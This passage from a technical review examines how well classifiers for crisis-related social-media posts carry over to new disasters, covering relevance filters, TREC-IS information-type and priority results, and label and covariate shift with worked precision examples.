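People still use such lists, often tuned by hand to one event. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) describes one for tweets from Hurricane Harvey. A tweet had to contain at least one word from a list that includes "flood", "trapped", "stuck", "bridge" and "bayou", and no word from a second list aimed at spam, politics and entertainment. This cut some 24 million tweets to 458,453, or 1.9%. The filter would reject the invented Harnby post "Gran's on the roof at 6 Weir Cottages, send a boat" because it contains none of the required words. The second list includes "love", "heart" and "tears", so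 the filter would also reject a rescue request that ends "love to anyone who can help".

The precision of 0.989 would not carry over to a stream of posts collected by keyword, where the unwanted posts contain the keywords too. In *DisImpact* (2026), the query for "hurricane" also returned posts about the Miami Hurricanes football team, and a language model that reads text and images removed the unrelated posts.

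### General filters against specialised ones

The averages so far include every specialised filter, good or bad. Wiegmann and colleagues also published the score of the best filter for each type of test disaster:

| Type of the test disasters | Best specialised filter | Best general filter | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.275 |
| Earthquake | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.614 |
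| Flood | 0.891 | 0.916 | 0.691 |
| Hurricane | 0.929 | 0.883 | 0.672 |
| Industrial | 0.886 (trained on wildfires) | 0.973 | 0.799 |
| Societal | 0.869 | 0.864 | 0.596 |
| Transportation | 0.937 | 0.984 | 0.648 |
| Wildfire | 0.925 (trained on floods) | 0.929 | 0.497 |
| Other | 0.680 (trained on earthquakes) | 0.739 | 0.258 |

The published averages are 0.888 for the best specialised filters and 0.906 for the best general ones. The 0.888 includes the unusual disasters and counts only the best specialised filter for each row, unlike the 0.889 in the first table, which averages all filters on disasters of their own type.

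When the general filter was tested on a disaster of one of the eight named types, it had already trained on other disasters of that type. Mixing the types did little harm in these tests; the largest deficit was 0.046, for hurricanes. Only the last row, which consists of the meteor and the haze, shows how the filter handles a type that was absent from training.

On those two disasters, the general filter scored 0.739 and the best specialised one, trained on earthquakes, scored 0.680. That specialised filter was the best of 24 combinations of training type and network, and was picked after the results were known. The general filter's advantage could be larger in practice, because people responding to a meteor impact would not know in advance to choose the earthquake filter.

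However, the 0.739 came from the CNN, which wrongly flagged 12.2% of quiet-period tweets, compared with 4.7% for the general filter built on USE, which did best overall. Part of the gain on unusual disasters may therefore come from the filter flagging more tweets of every kind. Its recall was higher than the earthquake filter's (0.655 against 0.543), but its precision was lower (0.877 against 0.916).

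A flood filter was the best specialised filter for wildfires, and a wildfire filter was the best for industrial disasters. Wiegmann and colleagues leave the reasons open. The flood filter may have done well because people write about evacuations and lost homes in both floods and wildfires, and because the flood filters were trained on two disasters and the wildfire filters on one. The wildfire filter may have benefited from shared vocabulary, since the industrial group includes the nightclub fire and two explosions. But these two results are exceptions, and the average filter from another type scored only 0.544 on wildfires, so a team can't count on finding one that works well.

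The general filters also had more training data, which might account for their results. To test the effect of quantity, Wiegmann and colleagues trained filters for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes on 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 tweets, and compared them with a general filter for all three. The general filter was clearly better with few tweets, but the difference nearly vanished at 20,000, where the best filter reached an F1 of 0.93. The networks built on BERT and USE gained little beyond 2,000 tweets, whereas the CNN kept improving. With 20 tweets, the CNN was barely better than guessing, while the other two gave useful results.

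Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that a small network may simply pick up the main keywords from those 20 tweets, since people had used keywords to collect most of the disaster tweets. If so, a filter trained on floods works partly as a short list of flood words, which would help explain why it misses an epidemic. The size test covered only disasters of familiar types, so it doesn't show whether more tweets would help with an unfamiliar one. Training on a few other kinds of disaster would probably help more with that than training on more floods.

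### Other tests on unseen disasters

The results for familiar types of disaster agree with earlier work on convolutional networks, though the scores are somewhat higher, perhaps because of the easy negatives. *Robust filtering of crisis-related tweets* (Kersten, Kruspe and colleagues, 2019) reports an F1 of 0.83 on new events across several collections. Burel and Alani (2018) reported 0.84 on CrisisLexT26, but they used five-fold cross-validation, which doesn't by itself keep all the tweets from one event in the same fold. Wiegmann and colleagues report that older methods with hand-made features typically classified about 75% of tweets from new events correctly.

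*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* (Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2022) reports a more hopeful result for unfamiliar types of disaster. The team merged seven collections into one with 53 events and more than 160,000 messages in several languages, and never used the same event for both training and testing. In their hardest setting, the classifier learned from several types of disaster in one language and then had to recognise a different type in another language, for example explosions in Spanish after training on earthquakes and floods in English. They report an F1 of 80.0% in this setting.

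This result seems to conflict with the 0.491, since a change of language should make the task harder. The main difference is probably the training data. A specialised filter in the 2020 experiment learned from only one type of disaster, while Sánchez and colleagues trained on several types, much as a general filter does. Their 80.0% is close to the 0.739 that the general filter reached on the meteor and the haze. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different events and ways of representing the text, but both results suggest that a filter trained on varied disasters finds a good share of the posts about a new kind of disaster.

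There are few newer tests of relevance filters on unseen events. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* notes that research has shifted from relevance to finding actionable tweets, and the 2025 test on unseen events by Seeberger and colleagues covers information types rather than relevance.

*Towards Fine-grained Relevance Scoring of Social Media Posts in Disaster Response* (Hanny, Kramer and colleagues, 2026) tests relevance classification on 4,574 posts from five disasters between 2020 and 2023. Each post is labelled as unrelated, related but not relevant to responders, or relevant. A language model pre-trained on tweets reached a macro-F1 of 0.779 from the text alone. Adding each post's distance from the disaster in space and time raised the best score to 0.810, and adding the event type and the position of the disaster area raised it to 0.823.

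All five disasters supplied both training and test posts, so none of these scores estimates accuracy on a new event. The last step is the most doubtful, because the location of the disaster area practically identifies the disaster. Distance in space and time is more promising because it doesn't depend on the vocabulary of past events, but it requires posts with a location and someone who knows where the damage is.

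Large language models may have the opposite weakness to the specialised filters of 2020, accepting irrelevant texts rather than missing relevant ones. In *Retrieving Floods without Floodlights* (2026), a test on German news articles, one such model found every article about storms and wildfires, but only 61.4% of the articles it selected for storms and 66.2% of those it selected for wildfires were relevant. News articles are longer and tidier than social-media posts, so these figures may not carry over.

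### Which filter to have ready

A general filter is the safer choice for a team that can't know what type of disaster it will face next. Wiegmann and colleagues recommend one unless the team cares about only one type of disaster, or needs as few false alarms as possible and can accept the risk of having the wrong filter.

The best hurricane filter scored 0.046 higher than the general one on a new hurricane, while a filter for another disaster type scored on average 0.436 lower than a hurricane filter. The general filter therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of using a filter for the wrong disaster type is more than about one in ten (0.046 ÷ 0.436). This estimate is rough because it mixes best-filter figures with averages.

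A coastal agency that deals with hurricanes every year could reasonably keep a hurricane filter. A national emergency centre could not have a specialised filter for every type of disaster, so it would still need a way to filter posts about disasters that fit none of the types it had covered. Even when the type seems obvious, one disaster can set off another. An earthquake may start fires or damage a chemical plant, and posts about those might not resemble the earthquake posts in the training data.

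A team could also run a keyword list alongside the general filter and keep any post that either one flags. The list would add few false alarms from everyday posts, and staff can add a word to it within minutes of noticing missed posts. Wiegmann and colleagues didn't test this combination, so it is unknown how many relevant posts the list would catch that the filter misses.

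## Do priority, factual and sentiment labels carry over to new events?

Some labels carry over to new events, but none do so reliably. In the last and largest test, the best system found 78% of the weather reports in its test events, 47% of the expressions of feeling and 32% of the requests for rescue. Most of the posts it flagged under each of these labels did not belong there.

These figures come from 2021, the final year of the TREC-IS contest. In each edition, teams trained systems on labelled tweets from earlier events, then used them to assign information types and priorities to tweets from new events.

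### Scores from 2018 to 2021

*TREC Incident Streams*, the overview of the first edition, covers 15 test events and reports that more than 10% of the posts were actionable. *Incident streams 2019* adds 12 new events over that year's two editions. According to Buntain and colleagues, the early systems were fairly good at recognising news and expressions of feeling but struggled with requests for search and rescue.

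The table starts in 2020, when the organisers began scoring priority by F1 instead of squared error. Each cell gives the best run's score, then the median. A run is one set of answers, and a team could submit several.

| Edition | Labelled test events | F1, all 25 types | F1, six actionable types | Priority F1 | Correlation with assessors' priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-A | 15 | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.28 / 0.22 | Not reported |
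| 2020-B | 13 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.15 | Not reported |
| 2021-A | 7 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.21 |
| 2021-B | 26 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| 2021, all labels | 26 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.24 |

The 2021 figures come from *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track* (Wang and Lillis, 2021), which describes the last column as recall. However, the organisers define it as Pearson's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The best scores in a row often come from different runs.

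No score in the table reaches 0.4. The scores are a poor measure of progress because the test events, the training data and the method of choosing posts for labelling all changed between editions. Scores in the last row may also be slightly too high, because the organisers released labels for some of the test posts in the summer of 2021 and later entries could have trained on them.

Low scores alone aren't evidence that the labels transfer badly. No TREC-IS team trained a comparison system on the test events, so the transfer loss can't be calculated. We also don't know how well a second human assessor would have scored. Nguyen and colleagues trained some classifiers on other events and some on the test event, and found a loss in macro-F1 over six labels of at most 0.06. Much of the difficulty in TREC-IS therefore probably comes from the labels rather than the change of event.

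### How one system works

Runs from University College Dublin (UCD) had the best score in every column for 2020-B. Wang and Lillis (2021), in *Multi-task transfer learning for finding actionable information from crisis-related messages*, describe the system, which learns types and priority together:

1. The system takes the raw text of a tweet, up to 256 words or pieces of words.
2. A language model such as BERT turns the text into a list of numbers.
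3. A small output layer turns this list into 25 probabilities, one for each information type. They need not add up to 1, because a post can have several types.
4. Another output layer turns the same list into a priority score between 0 and 1.
5. During training, an algorithm measures the error of both outputs against the assessors' labels, adds the two errors together, and adjusts the output layers and the language model to reduce the total.

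Both errors change the same language model, so what it learns from the priority labels can also help it to recognise types.

Wang and Lillis trained four such models, each built on a different member of the BERT family, and combined their answers. They gave each post every type that any model assigned, along with the highest priority that any model assigned. If one model gives the Mill Lane post a probability of 0.4 for a rescue request and another gives it 0.6, a combined system with a cut-off of 0.5 labels it a rescue request.

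This rule finds more of the wanted posts but also keeps every model's false alarms. In 2021, UCD's single models had F1 scores between 0.233 and 0.254 on the actionable types. Combining three models raised F1 to 0.267 but lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.87. Taking the highest priority also makes posts look more urgent, which may be why the combined system had a priority F1 of only 0.20 in 2020-B, when a single model, T5, reached 0.30. T5 writes its answers as text. Wang and Lillis gave it the tweet, a question about how urgent the tweet was, and the four levels to choose from.

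In the 2021 overview, Buntain and colleagues attribute the two best teams' lead to training on types and priority together. A team that trained on them separately did about as well on types but worse on priority. The teams also used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

### Results for each label

TREC published separate scores for each label for UCD's best 2021 system. The system combined three models built on DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, and marked a post irrelevant only if that was the most probable label. The test covered 55,843 labelled posts from 26 events. Asterisks mark the six actionable types.

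| Information type | Posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 32,576 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Location | 14,518 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Weather | 5,019 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Facts and figures | 5,999 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Service available* | 2,009 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Call for donations | 568 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Request for information | 602 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
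| Advice | 3,241 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Call to leave or go to an area* | 1,197 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Hashtags | 7,436 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Sentiment | 4,573 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Request for goods or services* | 391 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| News | 5,519 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Images or video | 7,059 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Emerging threat* | 3,389 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Call for volunteers | 300 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
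| Second-hand observation | 5,464 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Official statement | 2,640 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Request for search and rescue* | 106 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Clean-up | 262 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| First-hand observation | 1,708 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| New sub-event* | 1,115 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Original event | 3,005 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Discussion | 580 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
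| Contextual information | 1,497 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

**Irrelevant posts.** Discarding everything that the system marked irrelevant would have left about 39,900 posts, 48% of them irrelevant, and would have removed about 11% of the relevant posts. The relevance filters that Wiegmann and colleagues tested did much better on familiar types of disaster, but they had easier posts to reject. The irrelevant posts in TREC-IS came from collections about the disasters, and many were in the test because some system had ranked them highly under one of the labels.

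The early finding that systems handle sentiment and news well looks weaker in 2021. Sentiment ranks 11th of the 25 labels by F1, and news ranks 13th. The system found 63% of the news posts, but nearly four out of five posts it labelled as news were something else. Part of the change may come from that year's deeper search for test posts. Buntain and colleagues found that sentiment scores were among those that fell most when assessors labelled posts further down the systems' rankings. Systems probably recognise standard prayer messages in any disaster but have more trouble with less typical expressions of feeling.

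Factual labels vary widely in how well they carry over, with scores from 0.08 to 0.50. Weather reports do well, probably because words for wind and rain change little from storm to storm. Figures such as casualty counts also do fairly well. First-hand observations, which a responder might value more, score only 0.12.

The system flagged 261 posts as requests for search and rescue, of which 34 were correct, and missed another 72 requests. The misses are the more serious failure, because reading 261 posts to find 34 requests is little work compared with reading 55,843. For goods and services, the system flagged 319 posts and found 115 of the 391 requests.

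Which labels score higher also varies between editions. UCD's combined 2020 system did better on emerging threats than on requests for goods, but in 2021 the requests scored higher.

### What the average hides

The system's average F1 was 0.295 over all 25 types and 0.278 over the six actionable ones. Scores varied widely among the actionable types, with 0.42 for available services and 0.08 for new sub-events, so a team looking for trapped people can't use the average to judge how well the system would find the posts it needs.

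The average over 25 types is even less informative, because only six of them are actionable. If the system had scored zero on all six, its overall average would still have been 0.228. In 2020-A, two runs had similar averages over all types (0.172 and 0.158), but the first scored 0.167 on the actionable types and the second scored 0.079.

Accuracy is an even worse guide, because systems can score well by rarely flagging anything. In the 2020-A results, a dummy system that flagged no posts as actionable had an accuracy of 0.94, higher than any competitor's.

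### Why some labels do worse than others

Rare labels give a classifier few examples to learn from. NIST's *Proceedings* (2019) contain a complaint from one team about extremely unbalanced training data. In the table above, common labels do tend to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between the number of posts and F1. This falls to 0.32 without irrelevant posts and locations, the two most common labels. (These are counts of test posts, and the proportions in the training data may have been different.)

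Common labels get higher F1 scores partly because of how F1 is calculated. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.41 for locations, which appear in about a quarter of the posts, but only 0.004 for search and rescue. The 0.19 for rescue requests is therefore much further above this baseline than the 0.51 for locations, even though it is far less useful to a responder.

Labels of similar frequency can also have very different F1 scores, which rarity can't explain. The 568 calls for donations scored 0.39, while the 580 discussion posts scored 0.05. Advice and posts about the original event each had a little over 3,000 posts, but advice scored 0.38 and posts about the original event scored 0.08.

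Vague definitions probably account for some of them. A call for donations asks people to give money or goods, but discussion is defined only as users discussing the event. The organisers' list gives a news headline as an example of both news and contextual information. If assessors don't choose between such labels consistently, a classifier can't learn the distinction from their choices.

Removing labels didn't clearly help. In 2020 the contest had a version with 11 types, but Buntain and colleagues concluded that systems trained on the full list did better even on those 11, so TREC dropped the short version in 2021. One team's four matching pairs of runs in 2020-B gave mixed results, though. The version trained on the short list scored much lower once (0.25 against 0.35), slightly higher twice and clearly higher once.

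Other labels depend on information outside the text. "Wall just went on Quay Street" reports a new sub-event when the first person posts it, but an hour later responders already know about the collapse. Whether the post is a first-hand observation depends on whether its author saw the collapse, and whether it is an official statement depends on who runs the account. The labels for new sub-events, the original event, first-hand and second-hand observations, and official statements average 0.14. Discussion and contextual information average 0.05, and the other 18 labels average 0.36.

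This grouping is only suggestive, because it is easy to find reasons for low scores after seeing them. But of the remaining 18 labels, the three with the lowest scores are clean-up, search and rescue, and calls for volunteers, which are also the three rarest labels in the test. So rarity seems the most likely explanation for the poor results on rescue requests, even if it explains little elsewhere.

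Wang and Lillis tried to compensate for the rarity of some types of tweet by adding artificial examples. In one run they made small edits to existing tweets until every type had at least 500 training examples, and in another they had a language model write new tweets until every type had at least 1,000. The same model's F1 on the actionable types was 0.243 without the additions, 0.233 with the edited tweets and 0.216 with the generated ones. Rarity could still be a cause of the low scores, because reworded copies of a few rescue requests contain much less variety than several hundred real ones would.

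NIST's *Runs* describes entries in which another team, L3i, added context by giving RoBERTa the event's type and title along with each tweet. L3i and UCD were the two leading teams of 2021, but UCD had the best F1 for information types without this addition. A title such as "Harnby flood" wouldn't show where an author was or what responders already knew, so the experiment didn't test the main kind of missing context.

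### Priority scores on new events

Over all 2021 labels, the best run's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the assessors' priorities, so they account for about a tenth of the variation in the assessors' ratings. The median run's correlation was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

The organisers calculate the correlation separately for the posts of each information type and then average the results. A system therefore gets no credit for knowing that rescue requests usually matter more than prayers, only for ranking one rescue request above another or one prayer above another. Its priorities may be more useful for sorting a mixed queue than 0.32 suggests. (The published averages over all types are also about 4% too low, because the scoring program adds up 24 correlations and divides by 25.)

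A different measure, nDCG@100, scores the 100 posts that a system ranks as most urgent in each event. Critical posts count for more than important ones, and posts near the top count for more than those lower down. The total is then divided by the best possible total. In 2020-A the best run scored 0.49 and a dummy that gave every post the same priority scored 0.37, so the best run covered less than a fifth of the distance between the dummy and a perfect ranking. The best score over all 2021 labels was also 0.49.

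For UCD's best system of 2021, this score ranged from 0.15 for a shooting at a block party in Brooklyn to 0.92 for a tornado outbreak. The number of urgent posts differed greatly between events. In eight of the 26 events, including that outbreak, assessors marked at least 100 posts critical. When critical posts are that common, even a poor ranking can put many of them in the top 100.

The type scores also vary between events, even within one type of disaster. UCD's system had an average F1 of 0.34 on the Kincade wildfire in California and 0.07 on the Alberta wildfires. Three of the test events were successive days of the same series of tornadoes, and the system scored 0.49, 0.27 and 0.15 on them. Different assessors may have labelled the three days, and a label with only a few posts can change an event's average a lot. Even so, a team evidently can't use its score on one tornado to predict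 its score on another.

A post's priority depends on more than its information type. One of UCD's 2021 runs predicted each post's types, then gave the post the average priority of those types in the training data. It recognised types almost as well as a jointly trained model (0.26 against 0.28), but its priorities correlated only about half as strongly with the assessors' (0.14 against 0.29). Some of the difference may come from the run's simpler model, which kept the language model fixed during training.

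The assessors also had information that most systems lacked, because they saw each tweet as it appeared on Twitter, with any pictures. Buntain and colleagues report an average priority of 0.62 for tweets with images and 0.49 for those without, on the scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 0.75. Posts meant for a local audience also received higher priorities than posts for the general public. A text classifier can sometimes infer the audience from the text, but it can't use a flood map attached as an image.

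Some researchers make the task easier by merging priority levels. *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020) puts high and critical posts in one class and low and medium posts in another. The classifier then avoids the hard decisions between high and critical and between low and medium, but a responder with hundreds of posts in the upper class would still need a way to order them.

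### The COVID-19 task

In the first 2020 edition, the organisers added a much larger change of event type. Systems trained on posts about floods, shootings and other emergencies had to label tweets about COVID-19 from Washington DC, Washington State and New York, without any pandemic posts in their training data.

The mix of labels was different. Weather reports almost disappeared, and images and emerging threats became less common. Advice, sentiment, discussion and reports of available services became more common. Service reports increased mostly because people shared the locations and opening times of testing centres. No label's share changed by more than about 15 percentage points, but a small change can be proportionally large for a rare label.

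The link between a post's type and its priority also changed. Assessors gave high priority less often than in other emergencies to advice, locations, official statements and new sub-events, and more often to clean-up and calls for volunteers. A system that had learned to treat official statements as urgent would therefore have ranked too many of them highly. The assessors' standard may also have changed. They rated more posts medium or high priority in the first edition than in the second, and Buntain and colleagues suggest that posts may have seemed more important early in 2020 because the pandemic was new.

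Even so, systems trained on general crisis data did significantly better on average than a baseline that labelled every post as low-priority advice. Compared with their results on ordinary emergencies, they were significantly worse at recognising post types and ranking the most urgent posts, but not at assigning the four priority levels.

Scores varied widely around the average. Five of the ten competing runs scored below another dummy system in the results, which had an F1 of 0.064 for information types. The best run reached 0.154. General crisis data therefore helped some systems, but it didn't guarantee a better result than a trivial rule.

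In the pandemic, systems performed about as well as in other emergencies on four of the seven types the organisers compared. They did clearly worse on emerging threats and calls for volunteers, and also missed more of the new sub-events. An emerging threat in a pandemic might be a delay in testing or someone breaking quarantine, which has little in common with rising water in a flood or a second gunman in a shooting.

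The second edition of 2020 allowed systems to train on the pandemic posts labelled in the first. UCD trained T5 on all the earlier data, including those posts, and entered it in both tasks:

| Measure | Other emergencies | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all types | 0.344 | 0.182 |
| F1, actionable types | 0.304 | 0.143 |
| Priority F1 | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.525 | 0.450 |

Here the model was trained on pandemic posts, but its score for types was still only about half as high. Much of the difficulty therefore probably came from something other than the event's novelty. However, the training data still contained far more posts about other emergencies, and the pandemic posts came from other places or an earlier period. Scores for priority again fell less than scores for type.

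Adding pandemic posts to the training data did not worsen results on ordinary emergencies. UCD's T5 had an F1 of 0.345 over all types without them and 0.344 with them, while its nDCG@100 rose from 0.504 to 0.525. TREC merged the pandemic task into the main one in 2021.

### After 2021

When the contest ended, the organisers left a public leaderboard open so that teams could keep submitting systems. They also pointed out that even with correctly labelled posts, a responder may still have to read the same news many times. Buntain and colleagues proposed extracting separate facts from the posts and tracking how many posts support each one.

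TREC's next disaster contest, CrisisFACTS, took up this idea in 2022. Competing systems extract facts from several sources, including Twitter and news sites, and combine them into daily summaries. They also rate each fact's importance, but the contest mainly judges the summaries, so its results don't extend the TREC-IS record of how well systems prioritize single posts.

There seems to be no newer cross-event test of priority of comparable size. Seeberger and colleagues (2025) used TREC-IS posts but scored information types. Hanny and colleagues (2026) used labels close to a priority scale but did not hold out any event for testing. The best available figures for priority on new events therefore still come from systems built in 2021.

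## Why does accuracy fall when the event is new?

A classifier loses accuracy on a new event when the posts, or the link between posts and labels, differ from those in its training data. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Let x be the text of a post and y its correct label. Each event then has a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that a randomly chosen post has that text and that label. There are two ways to factor it:

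p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each text is, and p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the text. In the other factoring, p(y) is the share of posts with each label, and p(x | y) describes how people word the posts that have it. Three kinds of shift follow from these terms:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | People in Houston write about the bayou and people in Harnby about the weir, but "trapped" points to a rescue request in both places |
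| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | One post in 20 asks for rescue in one flood and one in 200 in the next, in the same kinds of words |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | Possibly p(x) | "Water's in the street again" is an emergency in Harnby and a normal spring tide in a town built for it |

Most new events probably involve all three kinds of shift at once. Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse, because a change in the label shares alters p(y | x) for ambiguous posts. For example, "We need people on Mill Lane now" could come from someone who is trapped or someone filling sandbags, and the first reading becomes less likely if few people in the event need rescue. This is still label shift, because concept shift means a change in p(y | x) beyond what the new label shares explain.

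### The same classifier after Hurricanes Maria and Florence

Label shift, a change in how common each category is, can by itself greatly reduce a classifier's precision. In the training data that Alam and colleagues prepared from HumAID, requests or urgent needs make up 9.8% of tweets about Hurricane Maria (498 of 5,094) but 0.9% of those about Hurricane Florence (38 of 4,384).

Suppose that a classifier looks for these requests among N posts. Call the share of requests π, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f. There are Nπ requests, of which the classifier flags rNπ. There are N(1 − π) other posts, of which it wrongly flags fN(1 − π). Precision is the first number of flagged posts divided by the total, and N cancels:

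precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

As an illustration, assume the classifier finds 80% of requests (r = 0.80) and wrongly flags 2% of other tweets (f = 0.02) after both hurricanes. After Maria, it finds about 398 of the 498 requests and wrongly flags 92 other tweets, so its precision is 81%. After Florence, it finds 30 of the 38 requests and wrongly flags 87 other tweets, so its precision is 26%. Its F1 for requests falls from 0.81 to 0.39 even though r and f are unchanged, which could easily look like a failure to recognize requests in tweets about the new hurricane.

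*LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* lists the training counts for ten HumAID events. The last column below applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to each:

| Event | Training tweets | Caution and advice | Injured or dead people | Rescue, volunteering or donation | Requests or urgent needs | Precision for requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
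| Hurricane Maria | 5,094 | 154 | 211 | 1,384 | 498 | 81% |
| Kerala floods | 5,588 | 97 | 254 | 3,005 | 413 | 76% |
| Hurricane Harvey | 6,378 | 379 | 488 | 1,976 | 233 | 60% |
| Cyclone Idai | 2,753 | 62 | 303 | 1,308 | 100 | 60% |
| Hurricane Dorian | 5,329 | 958 | 42 | 691 | 125 | 49% |
| Hurricane Irma | 6,579 | 429 | 626 | 1,113 | 88 | 35% |
| Kaikoura earthquake | 1,536 | 345 | 73 | 145 | 17 | 31% |
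| California wildfires | 5,163 | 97 | 1,362 | 991 | 55 | 30% |
| Canada wildfires | 1,569 | 74 | – | 653 | 14 | 26% |
| Hurricane Florence | 4,384 | 917 | 208 | 1,034 | 38 | 26% |

(The dash marks a label that Alam and colleagues dropped from their experiments because the event had fewer than 15 such tweets.)

Precision for the five hurricanes ranges from 26% to 81%, so a team could not have predicted it from the event type. Precision would also be lower on the live stream. Alam and colleagues discarded tweets that a preliminary classifier marked as not humanitarian, then sampled from each predicted label to get a fair spread, so rare labels are probably more common in HumAID than in the live stream. If one post in 1,000 were a request, the same classifier would have a precision of about 4%.

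The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate, f, stays at 0.02, but f can change even if people word their tweets the same way. It is an average over all the other labels, and the mix of those labels also changes between events. Warnings make up 21% of the Florence tweets but 3% of the Maria tweets. If the classifier mistakes warnings for requests more often than it mistakes prayers for requests, f will be higher after Florence.

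Label shift also makes the classifier's confidence misleading. The odds that a flagged post is a request equal r ÷ f multiplied by the odds that any post in the event is a request, π ÷ (1 − π). The odds for any post were about 12 times higher after Maria than after Florence. A tweet with a 90% chance of being a request in Maria (odds of 9 to 1) therefore has only a 42% chance in Florence if the wording of requests and other posts is unchanged. A team that knew the share of requests in the new event could correct the classifier's confidence without retraining it.

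An uneven mix of labels can lower macro-F1 even when the classifier has learned from the event itself. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches* gives this as a likely reason for low scores on the Kerala floods and Cyclone Idai, where one label covers about half the training tweets. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the largest label for Hurricane Dorian covers only 19%, yet the paper's best method for very small labelled sets scored 0.554 there, about the same as for Kerala (0.560) and Idai (0.552).

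### How much the mix varies between disasters

HumAID's sampling distorts its label shares, so an older collection is a better guide to how much they really vary. For CrisisLexT26, Olteanu and colleagues had people label random samples of the keyword-matched tweets from each of 26 crises. These are the shares among tweets related to the crisis:

| Information type | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
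| Other useful information | 32% | 7% | 59% |
| Sympathy and emotional support | 20% | 3% | 52% |
| Affected individuals | 20% | 5% | 57% |
| Donations and volunteering | 10% | 0% | 44% |
| Caution and advice | 10% | 0% | 34% |
| Infrastructure and utilities | 7% | 0% | 22% |

Some of this variation is predictable. Sudden disasters leave no time for warnings, so caution and advice made up at most 8% of the tweets in nearly all of them. The exceptions were the 2012 earthquakes in Italy, where aftershocks followed for days, and in Costa Rica, where authorities issued tsunami alerts. The four crises with the most sympathy were all sudden. When Olteanu and colleagues grouped the crises by their mix of information types, most of the human-caused ones clustered together, separate from most of the natural ones.

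Two disasters of the same type in the same country can still produce very different tweets. Typhoons Pablo (2012) and Yolanda (2013) both struck the Philippines, but warnings and advice made up at least 22% of the tweets about Pablo and no more than 17% of those about Yolanda. Eyewitnesses wrote at least 13% of the Pablo tweets but no more than 6% of the Yolanda tweets. Donations and volunteering were the subject of 44% of the Yolanda tweets, the highest share of all 26 crises.

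The collection period may account for part of the difference between the typhoons. Olteanu and colleagues collected tweets about Pablo for 21 days after it formed and about Yolanda for 58 days. They found that warnings and sympathy generally come first, within about 12 to 24 hours of the peak, followed by reports on affected people and infrastructure, and then posts about donations. A longer collection will therefore contain more posts about donations. Label shares also change during a single disaster because of this pattern, so a cut-off that suits the first night may be wrong a week later.

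### Place names, hashtags and casualty figures

Classifiers learn the words that determine a post's label, but they also learn event-specific cues, meaning words tied to one event, such as the hashtag #HarnbySOS. Covariate shift would do little harm to a classifier that had not learned these cues.

Accuracy can fall in a new event because a classifier has learned details specific to past ones. The labelling instructions for CrisisLexT26 include the example tweet "Up to 100,000 people face evacuation in Colorado", labelled "affected individuals". The words "face evacuation" would support that label in any disaster, but a classifier trained on many such tweets from one fire can predict it from "Colorado" or "100,000". It may then learn less from "evacuation", and in the next disaster the other two cues are gone. Casualty figures cause the same problem because news accounts repeat a death toll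 in hundreds of posts until the number itself predicts the label, and the next disaster has a different toll.

A classifier can learn to treat a place name as a cue for a label, even if the name has nothing to do with the label, because the label was more common in posts about that place. In the full HumAID dataset, 4,294 of the 8,056 tweets about the Kerala floods (53%) concern rescue, volunteering or donations, compared with 25% of tweets about the other 18 events. If "Kerala" appeared in every tweet about those floods and in no others, a classifier trained on all 19 events would correctly learn that the word raises the odds of this label three and a half times. If the next post that mentioned Kerala were a storm warning, the word would still push the classifier towards the same label.

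Three Kerala tweets printed by Alam and colleagues show how little hashtags and place names help a responder. One reports volunteers handing out food and medicine, one is a plea to the prime minister for army help, and one offers prayers. The third has different Kerala hashtags from the first two, which share #KeralaFloodRelief. The first two also name the same town, Chenganoor, so within this event the town's name can't distinguish the offer of help from the request for it.

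Cleaning the text removes only some of these cues. Alam and colleagues deleted numbers, including casualty figures, before training, but they removed only the # sign from hashtags, so "KeralaFloodRelief" stayed in as a word. Seeberger and Riedhammer found that classifiers overfit to the events in TREC-IS, which suggests that larger language models have the same problem.

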